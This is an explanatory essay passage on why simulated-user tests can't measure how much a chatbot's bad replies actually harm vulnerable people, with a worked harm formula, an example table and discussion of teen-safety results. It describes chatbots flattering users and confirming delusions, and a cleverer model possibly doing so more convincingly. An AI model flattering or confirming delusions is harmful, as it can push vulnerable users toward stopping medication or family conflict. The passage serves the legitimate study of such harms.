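Simulated users and test accounts can show how a chatbot responds to someone who seems vulnerable, but not how the response affects a vulnerable person. Flattery could lead such a person to stop taking medication or quarrel with their family, but it can't have those effects on a simulated user such as Kimi K2. The tester who plays Priya is also in no more danger after the conversation than before it.

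To estimate how many people a model harms, a company needs three numbers:

people harmed = conversations of this kind × share with a bad reply × extra chance of harm from a bad reply

A simulation measures only the share with a bad reply. Suppose that users express a delusion in a million conversations a week, and that simulations show bad replies in 30% of such conversations with an old version and 10% with a new one. The number of people harmed still depends on what a bad reply does:

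| Extra chance of harm from a bad reply | Harmed by old version | Harmed by new version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| 1% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 15,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

If a bad reply from either version is equally dangerous, the company can conclude that the new version does a third as much harm, even without knowing how much harm either does. However, a cleverer model might encourage delusions less often but more convincingly. If each of its bad replies were four times as likely to cause harm, the new version would harm a third more people than the old one.

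The results for ChatGPT for Teens are hard to interpret for the same reason. ChatGPT named crisis lines less often but sent teenagers to a trusted adult more often, and its replies became about half as long. The psychiatrists had good reason to expect a crisis resource. But whether teenagers are worse off overall depends on how many would have phoned the crisis line, how many will talk to an adult, and how many read a long reply to the end, none of which testers following a script can find out.

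Real people can also leave the conversation. Kimi K2 kept talking for all 20 replies, but a person might switch to a more agreeable chatbot after being contradicted. The firmer chatbot would then have fewer delusional conversations without having helped anyone. The simulation seems realistic in other ways. Sharma and colleagues found that users in conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs mostly sought confirmation and built on the answers, as a simulated believer does.

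To measure how much a bad reply raises the chance of harm, researchers need participants whom the reply can affect. Cheng and colleagues could do this because the likely harm was small, such as not apologising after a minor quarrel. Researchers can't ethically assign people with psychosis to a chatbot that is likely to confirm their delusions. For the most serious harms, they have to compare people who have already used different versions of a chatbot, without being sure what else differed between those people.
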